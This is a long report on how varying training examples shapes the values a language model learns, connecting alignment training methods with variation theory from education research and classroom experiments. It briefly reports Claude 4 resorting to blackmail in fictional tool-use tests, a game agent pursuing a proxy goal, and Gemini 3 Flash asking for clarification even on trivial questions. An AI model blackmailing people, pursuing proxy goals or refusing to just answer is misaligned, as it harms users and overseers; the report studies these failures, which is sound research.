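# How varying what differs between examples shapes the generalization of learned values

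## What does it mean for a model to learn a value from examples?

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that produces text one piece at a time. Developers want these models to have certain values, such as honesty towards users, but nobody knows how to write honesty into the numbers by hand. So they collect examples of the behaviour they want and adjust the numbers until the model's output resembles the examples. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that most current methods of alignment, the effort to make an AI system try to do what people want, work in this indirect way.

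A set of examples can contain no mistakes and still be consistent with more than one value. A model may fit every example but have learned something else that happened to accompany the good behaviour.

### The stages of training

Training runs in stages, and an "example" is a different thing in each. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the numbers that make up the model so that the actual next token becomes more probable. An example here is a stretch of ordinary text, usually not written to teach a model anything. The result is a base model, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet suited to practical use. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage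 in the making of a family of open models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the larger model, pretraining and the two shorter stages that directly followed it took about 47 of 56 days of computing. The later stages, in which developers shape how the model answers, took about nine.

A developer can also continue training a model on documents chosen for a purpose. This is sometimes called midtraining, a term with no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and the final stages, usually on more specialized text with some general text mixed in. When the purpose is to teach values, another model often writes the documents. For Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, researchers generated Reddit threads, blog posts, emails and research papers about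 a world in which the company's model, Gemini, has certain good traits. Each example in this kind of training is a document about how the assistant behaves, and the assistant need not speak in it. The documents may be based on a model spec or constitution, in which a developer states how its model should behave and why. Anthropic's constitution for its model, Claude, is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training Claude on documents about it.

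Fine-tuning on demonstrations uses a much smaller, chosen set of data. Each example is a prompt and a response for the model to imitate. The objective is still to make the given text more probable. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), this stage mostly draws out and formats abilities the model already has.

In preference training, each example is a prompt with two responses, one treated as better, and training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. Researchers at Google DeepMind produced such pairs by generating one response with the desired trait described in the model's instructions and the other without that description.

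In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own response instead of copying one, and a score, called the reward, determines whether training makes similar responses more or less probable. An example is therefore a prompt or task together with a way to score what the model does. The score may represent human preferences or come from a mechanical check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

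### Values, and cases the training did not contain

Here, a value is a consideration that settles how a model acts across many situations. This definition is based on behaviour, so it does not depend on the disputed question of whether a language model can care about anything. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used a similar definition in *Values in the Wild*, where they had language models label 308,210 conversations between Claude and its users. They counted as a value any normative consideration that appeared to influence a response, judging from what Claude wrote and making no claim about properties inside the model. They found 3,307 values, many tied to particular contexts. "Harm prevention", for instance, came up when Claude resisted a user. A label on a single conversation is weaker evidence than the first definition requires. An assistant that refuses one dishonest request may value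 honesty, or it may refuse most requests, and only its behaviour across a range of cases can distinguish the two.

Generalization is how a trained model behaves on cases outside its training data. It can be good or bad, since a model that refuses every request is also generalizing. A dimension of variation is any way in which examples can differ, such as topic, tone, stakes, or whether the model has tools it can act with. A case is out-of-distribution when it differs from the training examples along at least one dimension in a way that training did not cover, and it helps to say which dimension. Google DeepMind did so for four safety tests. Its training conversations were single exchanges in which a user wanted advice on something difficult. One test instead ran over many turns with a client whose delusions grew, and another gave the model access to emails and a direct conflict over its goals.

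A model can behave well in one kind of situation and badly in another. Kutasov and colleagues report that nearly all the environments used to train Anthropic's Claude 4 models to be harmless were chats without tools. In fictional scenarios where it could act through tools, Claude 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail. The researchers now attribute this largely to the near-absence of tool use in the harmlessness training.

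### The shop assistant

Suppose a shop uses a language model to talk to its customers, and staff tell the model what to pass on. The developer wants the model to refuse when staff ask it to mislead a customer and otherwise to do as they ask, and fine-tunes it on thousands of demonstrations. In some, the request is misleading ("Kindly inform customers that the warranty includes water damage", when it doesn't), and the model declines. In the others, the request is honest ("tell people we shut at 6 today"), and the model complies. All the misleading requests in the data are formal and all the honest ones are casual, perhaps because one person with a stiff prose style wrote all the misleading ones.

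Tone is a surface feature here, a property of the example that should not decide the behaviour. But it is confounded with dishonesty. Every request to mislead in the training data is formal and every honest request is casual, so the examples are not enough to determine whether tone or dishonesty matters. Four rules fit the data perfectly. The table compares them on the two kinds of request in the training data and on two new kinds, a casual request to mislead ("just say the kettle's new, nobody'll check") and a formal honest one ("Kindly inform customers that the shop closes at six o'clock").

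| Rule | Formal, misleading (training) | Casual, honest (training) | Casual, misleading (new) | Formal, honest (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to mislead | refuse | comply | refuse | comply |
| Refuse formal requests | refuse | comply | comply | refuse |
| Refuse only if both formal and misleading | refuse | comply | comply | comply |
| Refuse if either formal or misleading | refuse | comply | refuse | refuse |

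The rules agree in both training columns, so more data of the same two kinds will never separate them, but they differ considerably in use. An assistant that refuses formal requests will lie to customers for anyone who asks casually. It will also refuse honest requests that staff phrase formally, and they will probably complain. An assistant that refuses only requests that are both formal and dishonest is harder to catch. It never refuses an honest request, so nobody has a reason to investigate until someone casually asks it to lie.

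Preference training and reinforcement learning do not fix this by themselves. A preference pair compares two responses to the same request. A pair built on the warranty request shows that refusing is better than complying there, but all four rules already imply this, so the pair cannot distinguish between them. Rewards have the same limitation if the requests don't change.

### What decides between rules that fit equally well

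If the data do not determine which rule the model learns, its defaults must determine it. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives a minimal example. A network learns to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs, and in every training photo the top-left pixel happens to be red. Write x for the animal (0 or 1) and y for the colour of the pixel (0 for red, 1 for yellow). The network may have learned x, or it may equally have learned x ⊕ y, which equals x when the pixel is red and the opposite of x when it is yellow. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, and a network can represent both about equally easily. The puzzle goes back to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who in 1946 invented the colour "grue", which the paper defines as green until a certain date and blue afterwards. Every green emerald seen so far is also grue.

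They propose sparsity as a solution, meaning a preference for rules that depend on few features. Suppose the true rule and the learned rule each use at most k of an input's n features. They prove that, given enough training examples, a learned rule that fits those examples will also be accurate on new cases, however strange, provided that the features the two rules use are distributed as they were in training. Having to search for the right features adds only a k log n term to the number of examples required.

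Sparsity rules out x ⊕ y because it uses two features and x uses only one. In the shop example, it rules out "both" and "either" for the same reason, but it doesn't distinguish "refuse to mislead" from "refuse formal requests", which use one feature each. The theorem doesn't help choose between these two either, because it requires tone and honesty to vary together in the new cases as they did in training, and the new cases that matter are the ones where they don't.

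The model may even be more likely to learn the wrong rule. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) suggests that proxies, goals that match the intended one in training but diverge from it later, tend to be easier to learn, for instance because they rest on simpler features. In the standard example, a video game called CoinRun, an agent was rewarded for reaching a coin at the end of the level. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end. Both goals, the coin and the end of the level, belong to what *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) calls the training-compatible goal set, which contains all the goals consistent with what the agent did in training. In the shop, tone is plausibly the easier feature to learn, because a word like "kindly" reveals it, whereas spotting the lie requires knowing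 what the warranty covers.

A few counterexamples in the data may not be enough to change this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) starts from the observation that an agent with the wrong goal still earns close to the maximum reward when situations that distinguish the proxy from the true goal are rare in training. If one misleading request in a thousand were casual, the tone rule would make hardly any mistakes. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add a result from Bayesian statistics, that a learner with little data can favor a simple rule over a complex one that fits slightly better. The result concerns an idealized learner, and how closely ordinary training follows it is still uncertain.

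Something similar to the shop case happened with Gemini 3 Flash. Google DeepMind wanted to teach it "appropriate agency" and generated examples in which a user's question left something out and the model asked for clarification. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even in reply to "What is 1+1?". In the shop case, tone and honesty varied, but always together. Here, the questions written for the trait were apparently all unclear, so the examples fitted "ask when the question is unclear" and "ask" equally well. The researchers give a similar explanation, that a model trained on too much data of the form "if X then Y" learns to always do Y.

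Rival rules can also differ in something deeper than style. Askell and colleagues imagine training Claude to recommend professional help whenever an emotional topic comes up, even when this does not serve the person. They worry that the model would generalize to being the kind of entity that puts covering itself above the needs of the person it is talking to. This is a concern rather than a finding, but here too, two different considerations could have produced the same responses.

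### Why "more diverse data" is ambiguous

A common remedy for bad generalization is more diverse data. Suppose the shop's developer adds ten thousand requests about new products, in six languages. If the misleading requests are still all formal and the honest ones all casual, all four rules still fit. Two examples of a different kind would help more. A casual request to mislead, answered with a refusal, contradicts "refuse formal requests" and "refuse only if both". A formal honest request, answered helpfully, contradicts "refuse formal requests" and "refuse if either". Only the intended rule fits both examples, but rare cases carry little weight in training, so a developer would want a fair number of each.

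The research literature uses the word "diversity" with the same ambiguity. *Position* (2024) examines how the makers of 135 image and text datasets use the word, and calls for clearer definitions backed by measurements. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) cites a taxonomy with five definitions, which range from the content of the data to the background of the people who labelled it. For fine-tuning data alone, *From Macro to Micro* (2025) distinguishes variety among whole instructions, parts of instructions and single tokens, and makes the same three distinctions for responses.

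The kind of variation a developer chooses matters in practice. One easy way to vary a prompt is to retokenize it, which means splitting the same sentence into different tokens. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) tested on a small Llama model whether retokenized prompts could replace prompts with different meanings, and concluded that they could not. Retokenizing increased the number of distinct token sequences in the data but did not add the variety in meaning that generalization needed.

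So calling a set of examples "diverse" is not very informative unless we also specify what varies among them. To teach a model the intended value and not something correlated with it in the examples, we need to know which features of the examples of good behaviour should vary and which should stay the same. Ference Marton and colleagues developed variation theory in education research to explain why pupils often miss what a teacher is trying to show them, and it answers a version of this question for human learners. Experiments are needed to find out whether that answer also applies to language models.

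## What does variation theory say a learner must experience?

The central claim of variation theory is that a learner comes to notice an aspect of something by experiencing that aspect change while other things stay the same. Teachers often do the reverse by giving many examples that share the idea to be learned but differ in other ways, much as a developer might show a model refusals on a thousand different topics.

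### From describing understanding to explaining it

The theory grew out of phenomenography, the study of the different ways people understand the same thing, which Marton and others began in the 1970s. Åkerlind (2015), in *From Phenomenography to Variation Theory*, describes a case from law teaching. Lecturers interviewed 21 first-year students about legal reasoning and found three views of it. Some students saw it as a formula for predicting how a case will end, some as a way of interpreting the rules to a client's benefit, and some as a way of developing the law as society changes. On this account, a poor understanding is more incomplete than wrong. Students with the first view took both the rules and their meaning as fixed. Those with the second had noticed that people can interpret a rule in different ways, and those with the third had noticed that the rules themselves can change.

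In the 1990s critics called phenomenography purely descriptive, as Bussey, Orgill and Crippen (2012) recount. Researchers could record that two students in the same class had understood a topic differently, but not explain why. Marton's explanation, which he first set out with Shirley Booth in *Learning and Awareness* (1997), is that nobody can attend to every feature of a thing at once, so people who attend to different features understand it differently. In the theory's sense, learning means discerning an aspect for the first time, which is to notice it and tell it apart from the rest. Marton developed the theory further in *Necessary Conditions of Learning* (2015), and Kullberg, Ingerman and Marton (2024) adapt it for teachers in *Planning and Analyzing Teaching*.

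This is a narrow sense of learning. In his foreword to Lo's *Variation Theory and the Improvement of Teaching and Learning* (2012), Marton grants that making a meaning one's own is not the only kind of learning.

### What is taught and what the learner can notice

An object of learning is what the learner is supposed to become able to do, together with the aspects she must discern to do it. Marton and Pang (2006), in *On Some Necessary Conditions of Learning*, distinguish its content, such as supply and demand, from the capability pupils should gain, such as explaining a price change they haven't seen before. The same distinction applies to values, since a pupil may be able to define honesty but still fail to recognize a dishonest request.

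Variation theory distinguishes three objects of learning because what pupils learn can differ from what the teacher planned. The intended object is what the teacher wants pupils to learn, the enacted object is what the lesson makes it possible to learn, and the lived object is what they actually learn. Kullberg and colleagues describe a Swedish history lesson in which pupils were supposed to learn to explain events through agents (the people who act) and structures (the conditions that limit or enable them). The lesson was mostly about Napoleon's life, and pupils would have had to pick out the agents and structures in the story unaided. A teacher can easily miss this problem because someone who already understands the two concepts sees them throughout the story.

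A critical aspect is one that the learner must discern but has not yet. It depends on the learner as well as the subject, so a teacher cannot find it by studying the subject alone. In one of Kullberg and colleagues' examples, a five-year-old named Mike was working on subtraction. His teacher held up her little finger and asked how many it was, and he kept answering ten. When he counted along her hands, it became clear that he took "ten" to be the name of the last finger. He knew the order of the numbers but had not noticed that ten means all the fingers together, so more subtraction exercises would not have helped him much.

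Sometimes the critical aspect is one the learner must ignore. Some pupils think that an angle with long arms is larger than one with short arms. In three classes that the education researcher Ulla Runesson studied, the share of pupils who could distinguish an angle's size from the length of its arms ranged from 6 to 40 percent. Arm length corresponds to tone in the shop assistant example. To make arm length noticeable, a teacher can put a wide angle with short arms next to a narrow one with long arms.

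Telling learners about an aspect doesn't let them experience it. In another of the book's examples, a professor advises medical students to look at the colour of a patient's lips, but the advice would mean little if everyone's lips were the same colour.

### The argument from difference

Marton and Pang (2013), in *Meanings are acquired from experiencing differences against a background of sameness*, state the central argument most directly. It has four steps:

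1. To acquire a new meaning, a person has to discern an aspect of the world that she did not discern before.
2. Nobody can discern an aspect that never changes. If everything in the world were green, nobody could notice green.
3. A set of examples that share a meaning keeps that meaning constant. A child who has met dogs but no other animals cannot tell "dog" from "animal", however many dogs she meets.
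4. A change is noticeable only against a background of things that stay the same.

They conclude that people learn new meanings by experiencing differences against a background of sameness, and that teaching usually mistakenly presents sameness against a background of difference.

The third step is almost a matter of logic. Every dog the child has met was also an animal, so nothing in her experience favours one meaning over the other. Likewise, nothing favoured any one of the shop assistant's four rules over the others. Marton makes the same point about languages in his foreword to Lo's book, where he says that someone who doesn't know what English is won't find out by hearing a hundred people speak it. In their 2013 paper, Marton and Pang extend the point to ethics, writing that different examples of the same degree of virtue cannot teach anyone what virtue is.

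The fourth step is weaker. In the same paper they admit that when several things change at once, a learner may block out all of them except the one she happens to focus on. A constant background makes people more likely to notice the right aspect, but the green world suggested something stricter.

### Fodor's challenge

The argument is partly an answer to the American philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that nobody can learn a new concept by induction. Induction here means comparing cases that are alike in one respect and different in others to work out what they have in common. Marton and Pang explain the problem with an experiment in which children hear the made-up word "wug" for a red fuzzy triangle, a blue bumpy one and a green scratchy one. A child who has already noticed that things have shapes will see three triangles, and will correctly pick out a yellow squishy triangle as another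 wug. But she already had the idea of a triangle and has learned only a new word for it. A child who has never noticed shapes will not see what the three objects share, and a fourth triangle will not help her. Induction therefore cannot give a child a concept she lacks. Fodor thought that induction was the only explanation anyone had offered of how people learn concepts, so he concluded that concepts must be innate.

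Marton and Pang accept what Fodor says about induction but deny that induction is the only option. A teacher can instead show a triangle, a square and a circle that are alike in colour and texture. Because little besides the shape changes, the child has a chance to notice shape. They add that innate concepts would not solve the problem anyway, because a child born with the concept "dog" still could not separate it from "animal" if she had only ever met dogs.

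Contrast may not fully escape the challenge. A child who compares a triangle with a square must be able to register that they differ, and a defender of Fodor could ask where that ability came from. Marton and Pang don't need to answer this, because they hold that people must learn to discern a concept in the world whether or not it is innate, and that this kind of learning has conditions. Kullberg and colleagues go further, rejecting innate concepts and using variation theory to explain where new ones come from. Marton and Pang's more modest position is easier to defend and is sufficient for teaching.

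### Four patterns

In 2006 Marton and Pang listed four necessary conditions for learning: contrast, separation, generalization and fusion. This report calls the third the "generalization pattern"; it concerns what a learner meets, not how she behaves afterwards. Kullberg and colleagues now use "separation" as the general term for handling one critical aspect at a time, through either contrast or the generalization pattern.

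| Pattern | Aspect to be learned | Other aspects |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | changes | stay the same |
| Generalization pattern | stays the same | change |
| Fusion | several critical aspects change at once | may change too |

**Contrast.** To discern a quality, a learner must also experience something that excludes it. Marton and Pang's example is a short-sighted child who gets her first pair of glasses. Until then, she could not distinguish her sight from the world she saw, and a blurred tree was what a tree looked like to her. The glasses change her sight while the world stays the same, so she can now notice that she has sight and that it can be better or worse.

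**Separation.** A learner cannot discern one dimension of variation unless the others stay constant or vary at a different rate. Marton and Pang compare two plans for lessons on prices. One group of teachers planned to use a slimming service whenever demand rose and a bus service whenever it fell, so pupils could not separate the direction of the change from the kind of product. The other group planned to use face masks throughout, during an epidemic that had made everyone in Hong Kong familiar with the market for them. The shop assistant's training data also fail to meet this condition. A learner could separate tone from honesty even if tone varied, as long as the two did not vary together.

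In the **generalization** pattern, the aspect to be learned stays constant while other things change, so that the learner finds out how widely it applies. Marton's foreword gives the example of a lively writing style. Pupils first compare livelier and duller pieces with the same content, which is a contrast. Once they can recognize liveliness, they read lively pieces with different content and discover that liveliness does not belong to any one topic. Most teachers would begin with this second stage.

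**Fusion.** In real situations several aspects usually change together, and the learner has to take account of all of them. The law lecturers in Åkerlind's account wanted students to see that the outcome of a case can depend on how a court interprets a rule, so they wrote a series of cases about a man called Fred. In one he drives at 60 in a 40 zone, and the facts and the rule are both clear. In another he is recorded at 45, but the speed camera may be faulty, so the outcome depends on which facts his accuser can establish. In the last he is a passenger who accidentally sets the car moving, and the outcome depends on whether the court interprets this as "driving". Åkerlind criticizes the lecturers for also changing Fred's speed in every case, which is unnecessary and may distract students.

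### The recommended order

The usual advice is to start with contrast, then use generalization, and finally bring the aspects together in fusion. According to Åkerlind, teachers find keeping things constant the least intuitive part. They readily vary their examples, but they vary several aspects at once, so students easily miss the ones that matter.

The four conditions don't specify an order. Marton and colleagues recommended separating aspects before fusing them in 2004, but they presented this as a belief about what is more efficient. At least one result suggests otherwise. In *Teaching democracy*, Holmqvist Olander and Sandberg (2013) compared four versions of a lesson. Test scores rose by 91 percent in the group that met all the aspects of democracy together, in relation to the whole, and by 63, 32 and 29 percent in the other three. Perhaps the parts of a concept like democracy make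 little sense until a learner has some idea of the whole. Four groups are too few to settle the matter, but the result is a reason not to treat the recommended order as a rule, particularly for values such as honesty and fairness, which are also complex.

### A lesson about fairness

Some teaching about values has used the theory. Tväråna (2018), in *Theories of justice among eight-year-olds*, worked with two primary school teachers to teach 30 pupils aged eight and nine to reason about fairness. The lesson began with a contrast. Three siblings, aged four, eight and twelve, had to share a pack of ice cream fairly. The teacher kept the siblings and the ice cream the same and changed only the principle for dividing it: equally, according to need, or according to what each child deserved. In small groups, the pupils then chose a principle for each of several other goods, including sticking plasters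 from the school nurse, food in the canteen and help from the teacher. This second step was fusion, because the goods and the principles varied together.

The pupils easily understood that there is more than one principle of fairness, and they used the three names correctly in discussion. One group misunderstood the task at first and tried to divide the pocket money in one of the pictures into equal shares, as though "fair" could only mean "equal". But pupils rarely examined the principles critically, and they stated the assumptions behind their choices only when they disagreed. Tväråna suggests that the task may have caused this, because it drew attention to the differences between the principles and not to the assumptions behind them. Variation theory would predict this result. But there was no comparison group, and the pupils also had explicit instruction and a lot of discussion, so the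 study cannot show how much the contrast contributed. *Kritiskt omdöme i samhällskunskap*, Tväråna's doctoral thesis, contains five classroom studies of this kind, with pupils from primary to upper secondary school.

A lesson like this also falls short of teaching a value. Tväråna points out that examining other people's arguments is a different ability from taking an ethical stand oneself. Marton links the lesson to the value with the general premise that people act according to what things mean to them. This premise is doubtful for honesty, because a skilled liar has noticed exactly which statements are misleading and uses them to deceive. If the theory is right, a learner must notice the difference between honest and dishonest requests before she can act on it, but something else has to make her care about the difference, or at least act as though she did.

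### Necessary but not sufficient

Proponents of variation theory present its conditions as necessary for learning, but not sufficient. Marton and Pang call a pattern of variation an affordance, a term they borrow from the psychologist James Gibson, meaning an opportunity that a learner may or may not take. Åkerlind writes that students must encounter variation to notice it, but may still fail to notice it when they do. A lesson that meets all four conditions and fails is therefore not evidence against the theory.

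What a learner must experience also depends on what she already notices. In Cantonese, the pitch of a word affects its meaning. Speakers of languages without tones can hear the difference between two pitches, but they are not used to linking pitch to the meaning of a single word. Kullberg and colleagues report that, for these learners, it works better to change the tone while keeping the other sounds the same. In another study, young children learning Chinese words were meant to see each word as a whole. The most effective teaching covered the meaning, pronunciation and written form of each word together, one word at a time. Although both groups were learning Chinese words, a lesson designed for one would have suited the other badly.

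This makes the theory harder to apply than it looks from the table of patterns. Someone designing a good set of examples has to know what the learner can already tell apart, and can only find that out from how that learner responds.

### Can anyone learn an aspect that stays the same?

In *On generalization and variation theory* (2013), the education researcher Ho Cheong Lam identifies an apparent contradiction in the theory. In the generalization pattern, one aspect stays constant while others vary, and some learners eventually discern the constant aspect. But according to the theory, nobody can discern an aspect without experiencing variation in it, so it is unclear how these learners do it.

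The best available reply is that learners supply the variation from memory. Marton and Pang allowed for this in 2006. A person whose sight gets worse can notice the change by remembering how well she used to see, even though nothing in front of her provides the contrast. In the same way, a child who is shown only red objects can pick out their redness because she has seen other colours before. Almost every pupil brings many such contrasts to a lesson. A language model may also bring them to its first training examples of honesty, if its pretraining text described many lies.

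Learners can also imagine a contrast. One group in Tväråna's study agreed that the canteen should serve equal portions, and nobody had proposed anything else. A boy called Patrick raised an alternative himself in order to reject it, arguing that if the rule is five meatballs each, nobody could deserve eight. In other cases, the learner may have acquired less than it seems. A child who works out what "wug" means from three triangles is not a counterexample to the theory, because she has only attached a word to a shape she could already recognize.

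These replies are plausible, but if every learner who picks up a constant aspect must have remembered or imagined a contrast, no classroom result could count against the theory. To test it, researchers would need independent evidence of what the learners had met before, or an aspect that nobody could have met, such as a rule in an invented writing system. If some people still learned the rule from examples that all obeyed it, remembering a contrast would not explain their success, although imagining one still might.

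In the 2013 paper, Marton and Pang say that in a strict test, everyone who met the necessary conditions would learn the new meaning and nobody else would. They concede that this did not happen in their own experiment. The first requirement is too demanding, since a necessary condition need not be sufficient. The second is fair, and the experiment did not meet it, because some pupils learned without the recommended pattern. Marton and Pang respond that the theory concerns variation as the learner experiences it, while a researcher controls only the variation in the lesson. The connection between the two is probabilistic. This leaves a more modest claim, that more pupils will discern an aspect when it varies in the lesson against a constant background than when it does not. Unlike the claim about the green world, this one can be tested by teaching two groups differently and counting how many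 pupils in each group learn.

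## Do experiments with pupils support the theory?

Experiments with pupils partly support the theory. In several, beginners learned more when a critical aspect changed against a constant background. Pupils who already knew part of the topic usually gained little from this, and an experiment on equations went against the theory. Most of the experiments were small and tested pupils soon after the lesson. Marton or a close colleague was usually among the authors.

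### From lessons to experiments

Most research on variation theory consists of Learning Studies. A group of teachers choose something their pupils find difficult, plan a lesson using the theory, watch one member teach it, and revise it for the next class. Marton and Pang estimated in 2013 that teachers had carried out nearly a thousand of these studies. In almost all the published ones, pupils did better after the lesson than before. This is weak evidence for the theory, because every lesson was planned to fit it and there was no comparison group.

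A few studies added a comparison group. Teachers were randomly divided into two groups that planned lessons on the same topic with a researcher present, but the researcher explained variation theory to only one group. The lessons about face masks that Marton and Pang described in 2006 came from one such study. The pupils whose teachers knew the theory did much better. But in their 2013 paper, Marton and Pang concede that the theory group may have had other advantages, since the researcher knew which teachers had learned the theory. The researcher also identified the patterns of variation in each lesson only after watching it.

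A 2005 study by Lo and colleagues shows why this is a problem. Five classes of ten-year-olds in Hong Kong had a double lesson meant to show them that price depends on supply and demand. Children of this age tend to think a thing is expensive because it is big, beautiful or tasty. Groups of pupils bid in auctions for a mechanical dinosaur, a doll, a dinosaur card and a stationery set. The teacher changed the number of items for sale and, separately, the amount of money each group had to spend. In class 4B, the share of pupils who explained prices by both supply and demand rose from 10.3 to 61.5 percent. The other four classes ended between 9 and 23 percent.

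Lo and colleagues looked for something that only class 4B had done, and found that only 4B had kept the item for sale the same throughout. This fits the theory well. But classes differ in many ways, and anyone who searches for a feature unique to the best of five classes will probably find one, so the result is better treated as a hypothesis.

The theory was difficult to test in ordinary lessons. In 2010 Angelika Kullberg asked teachers to follow patterns of variation that had worked in earlier studies. Her results were broadly as she expected, but some teachers left out a variation they were supposed to include, and in some comparison classes pupils raised a variation that the lesson was meant to leave out. Researchers therefore began building the patterns into computer games and worksheets, which they could control.

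### The auction game

Marton and Pang turned the auction into a computer game for 78 pupils, also about ten years old, from four classes in one Hong Kong school. Within each class, they randomly gave half the pupils a version in which every item was a box of candy and the other half an otherwise identical version in which the goods changed.

| Round | Money per pupil | Items for sale | Same goods | Different goods |
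|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HK$400 | 9 | boxes of candy | nine kinds of snack |
| 2 | HK$200 | 9 | boxes of candy | nine kinds of soft drink |
| 3 | HK$200 | 7 | boxes of candy | seven kinds of ball |
| 4 | HK$400 | 6 | boxes of candy | six kinds of decoration |

Round 2 changed demand alone, round 3 changed supply alone, and round 4 changed both. After each round, the computer showed the average price so that pupils could connect it with what had changed. The session lasted about an hour and a half and ended with a five-minute summary, when the researcher read out the principle to everyone. Before and after the session, pupils imagined that they owned the school shop, where a hot dog or a box of biscuits cost HK$5. They wrote what price they would set and what they would consider in setting it.

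The number of pupils who took both supply and demand into account rose from 5 to 16 out of 40 with the same goods, and from 5 to 6 out of 38 with different goods. Marton and Pang compared the groups across all five kinds of answer and got p = 0.03, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance about three times in a hundred if the two versions worked equally well. The effect size was 0.32, where 0 means no association between the version and the answers. The groups had also differed somewhat before the game (p = 0.09), mostly in which mistaken explanations they gave. That earlier difference probably doesn't explain the result, since both groups began with five pupils who had the full understanding.

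Pupils had the same money, number of items and starting prices in both versions, and only the labels on the goods differed. Marton and Pang conclude that many pupils in the different-goods group failed to separate the relevant information from the irrelevant. Even after the explicit summary, 32 of the 38 pupils in that group and 24 of the 40 in the same-goods group didn't mention both supply and demand.

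The design leaves open whether irrelevant variation is harmful in itself or only when it is tied to what the pupil is supposed to notice. The goods changed at the same time as the money or the number of items, so when prices fell in round 2, a pupil could put this down to having less money or to bidding on soft drinks instead of snacks. As in the shop assistant example, an irrelevant feature was confounded with the relevant one. Marton and Pang themselves describe the goods as correlated with the changes in supply and demand. Suppose a third group had bid on the same nine kinds of snack in rounds 1 and 2, and on some of those snacks afterwards. The goods would still have varied, but the kind of goods would not have changed along with the market. If this group had done as well as the candy group, irrelevant variation would be harmful only when confounded with the relevant feature. A bad result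 would mean that it is harmful in itself, which would be a much stronger reason to keep the background constant.

### Learning Cantonese tones

The first experiment of this kind was about the difficulty that speakers of languages without tones have with the six tones of Cantonese. Ki (2007) suggests in *The Enigma of Cantonese Tones* that these speakers hear pitch as belonging to the sentence rather than the syllable, as when an English speaker's voice rises at the end of a question.

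In 2003 Wing-wah Ki and Marton taught such speakers nine Cantonese words, made by combining three tones with three segments (a segment here is a word's vowels and consonants, without its tone). Learners heard a word and chose its English meaning. Some practised in groups of three words with the same segment and different tones, and the others in groups of three with the same tone and different segments. All the learners met the same nine words, but those who had practised with varying tones became clearly better at telling words apart by tone.

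Because the words were the same, this experiment gives a cleaner comparison than the auction game. It shows that the way examples are grouped can change what people learn from them, but the reason is less certain. When three words share a tone, a learner can tell them apart by their vowels and consonants and has no reason to listen to the pitch. Any theory that says people attend to whatever helps them with the task would predict the same result. Variation theory makes the stronger claim that learners cannot discern a tone without meeting another one. The experiment was not designed to test this, and even the learners who practised one tone at a time met all three during the session.

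### One aspect at a time

Learners of Cantonese words must attend to both tone and segment, so the next question was whether to teach these separately first. *Computer-assisted Perceptual Learning of Cantonese Tones* (Ki, Ahlberg and Marton, 2006) compared two sequences using a computer program that gave learners feedback. One group practised with only the tone changing, then only the segment, then both. The other group practised with both changing from the start. The first group learned better. Both of the early tone experiments were reported in conference papers, and Marton and Pang's account of them gives the direction of the results but no scores, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

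Pang and Marton (2013), in *Interaction between the learners' initial grasp of the object of learning*, made a similar comparison in economics with three classes of 16- to 18-year-olds at one Hong Kong school. The students had to learn that when supply and demand both change, the effect on price depends on which changes more. They read news clippings about the market for face masks during the SARS epidemic. In the first clippings of Text A, only demand changed, rising by different amounts and then falling. In the next, only supply changed. Text B used the same clippings but combined changes in supply and demand from the start. Both texts then gave the same formal explanation with diagrams. The students worked alone for three 40-minute lessons.

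One test question was about a 1997 bird flu outbreak, when the Hong Kong government killed 1.2 million chickens and the price of chicken surprisingly fell. A good answer is that supply fell but demand fell more. No student gave such an answer before the lessons. Afterwards, 74.4 percent of the students who had used Text A did, compared with 40.0 percent of those who had used Text B. This difference is large, and it can't be due to a teacher because none was present. But Text A also sorted the news into what affected demand and what affected supply, which readers of Text B had to do themselves. The advantage may come partly from this extra guidance.

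### What pupils already know

Pang and Marton then repeated the experiment with 231 students from seven schools, chosen to cover the whole range of ability. This time they found no significant difference between the texts overall. But when they divided the students by their answers before the lessons, each text had worked about twice as well for one group as for the other. Among students who had not yet taken account of both supply and demand, the share with the target understanding rose by 68.8 percentage points with Text A and 36.1 with Text B. Among those who had, it rose by 33.3 points with Text A and 68.8 with Text B.

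This fits the idea that which aspects are critical depends on the learner. A student who already notices both supply and demand only has to learn how to combine them, so she needs to see them change together.

The second study's support for the theory is less clear. Its first aim was to test whether Text A's advantage would hold for a more varied group of students, and the advantage disappeared. Pang and Marton still count the result as support because of the pattern within the two subgroups. That pattern is striking, and they had theoretical reasons to expect it, but they describe exploring subgroups after finding no overall difference. A theory that can explain an advantage for Text A, no difference, or an advantage for Text B is difficult to refute unless researchers state in advance which students need which text. They could use a test before the lessons to decide this, and a new experiment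 that assigned texts on that basis would be more convincing.

Guo and Pang (2011), in *Learning a mathematical concept from comparing examples*, did make such a prediction in advance. Their topic was the altitude of a triangle, the line from a corner that meets the opposite side, or an extension of it, at a right angle. Many pupils think that an altitude has to be vertical on the page or lie inside the triangle. Guo and Pang identified six critical aspects. Three come from the definition: the line passes through a corner, it is perpendicular to a side, and that side is opposite the corner. The other three are sources of confusion, namely the line's orientation, whether it lies inside or outside the triangle, and which side it belongs to.

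They wrote three study packets:

- The full packet varied all six aspects separately and then together. For the first three, it paired a correct altitude with a line that was wrong in just one respect, such as one that missed the corner.
- The partial packet left out these incorrect lines, so it varied only the last three aspects separately.
- The third packet varied the aspects together without separating them first, as textbooks usually do.

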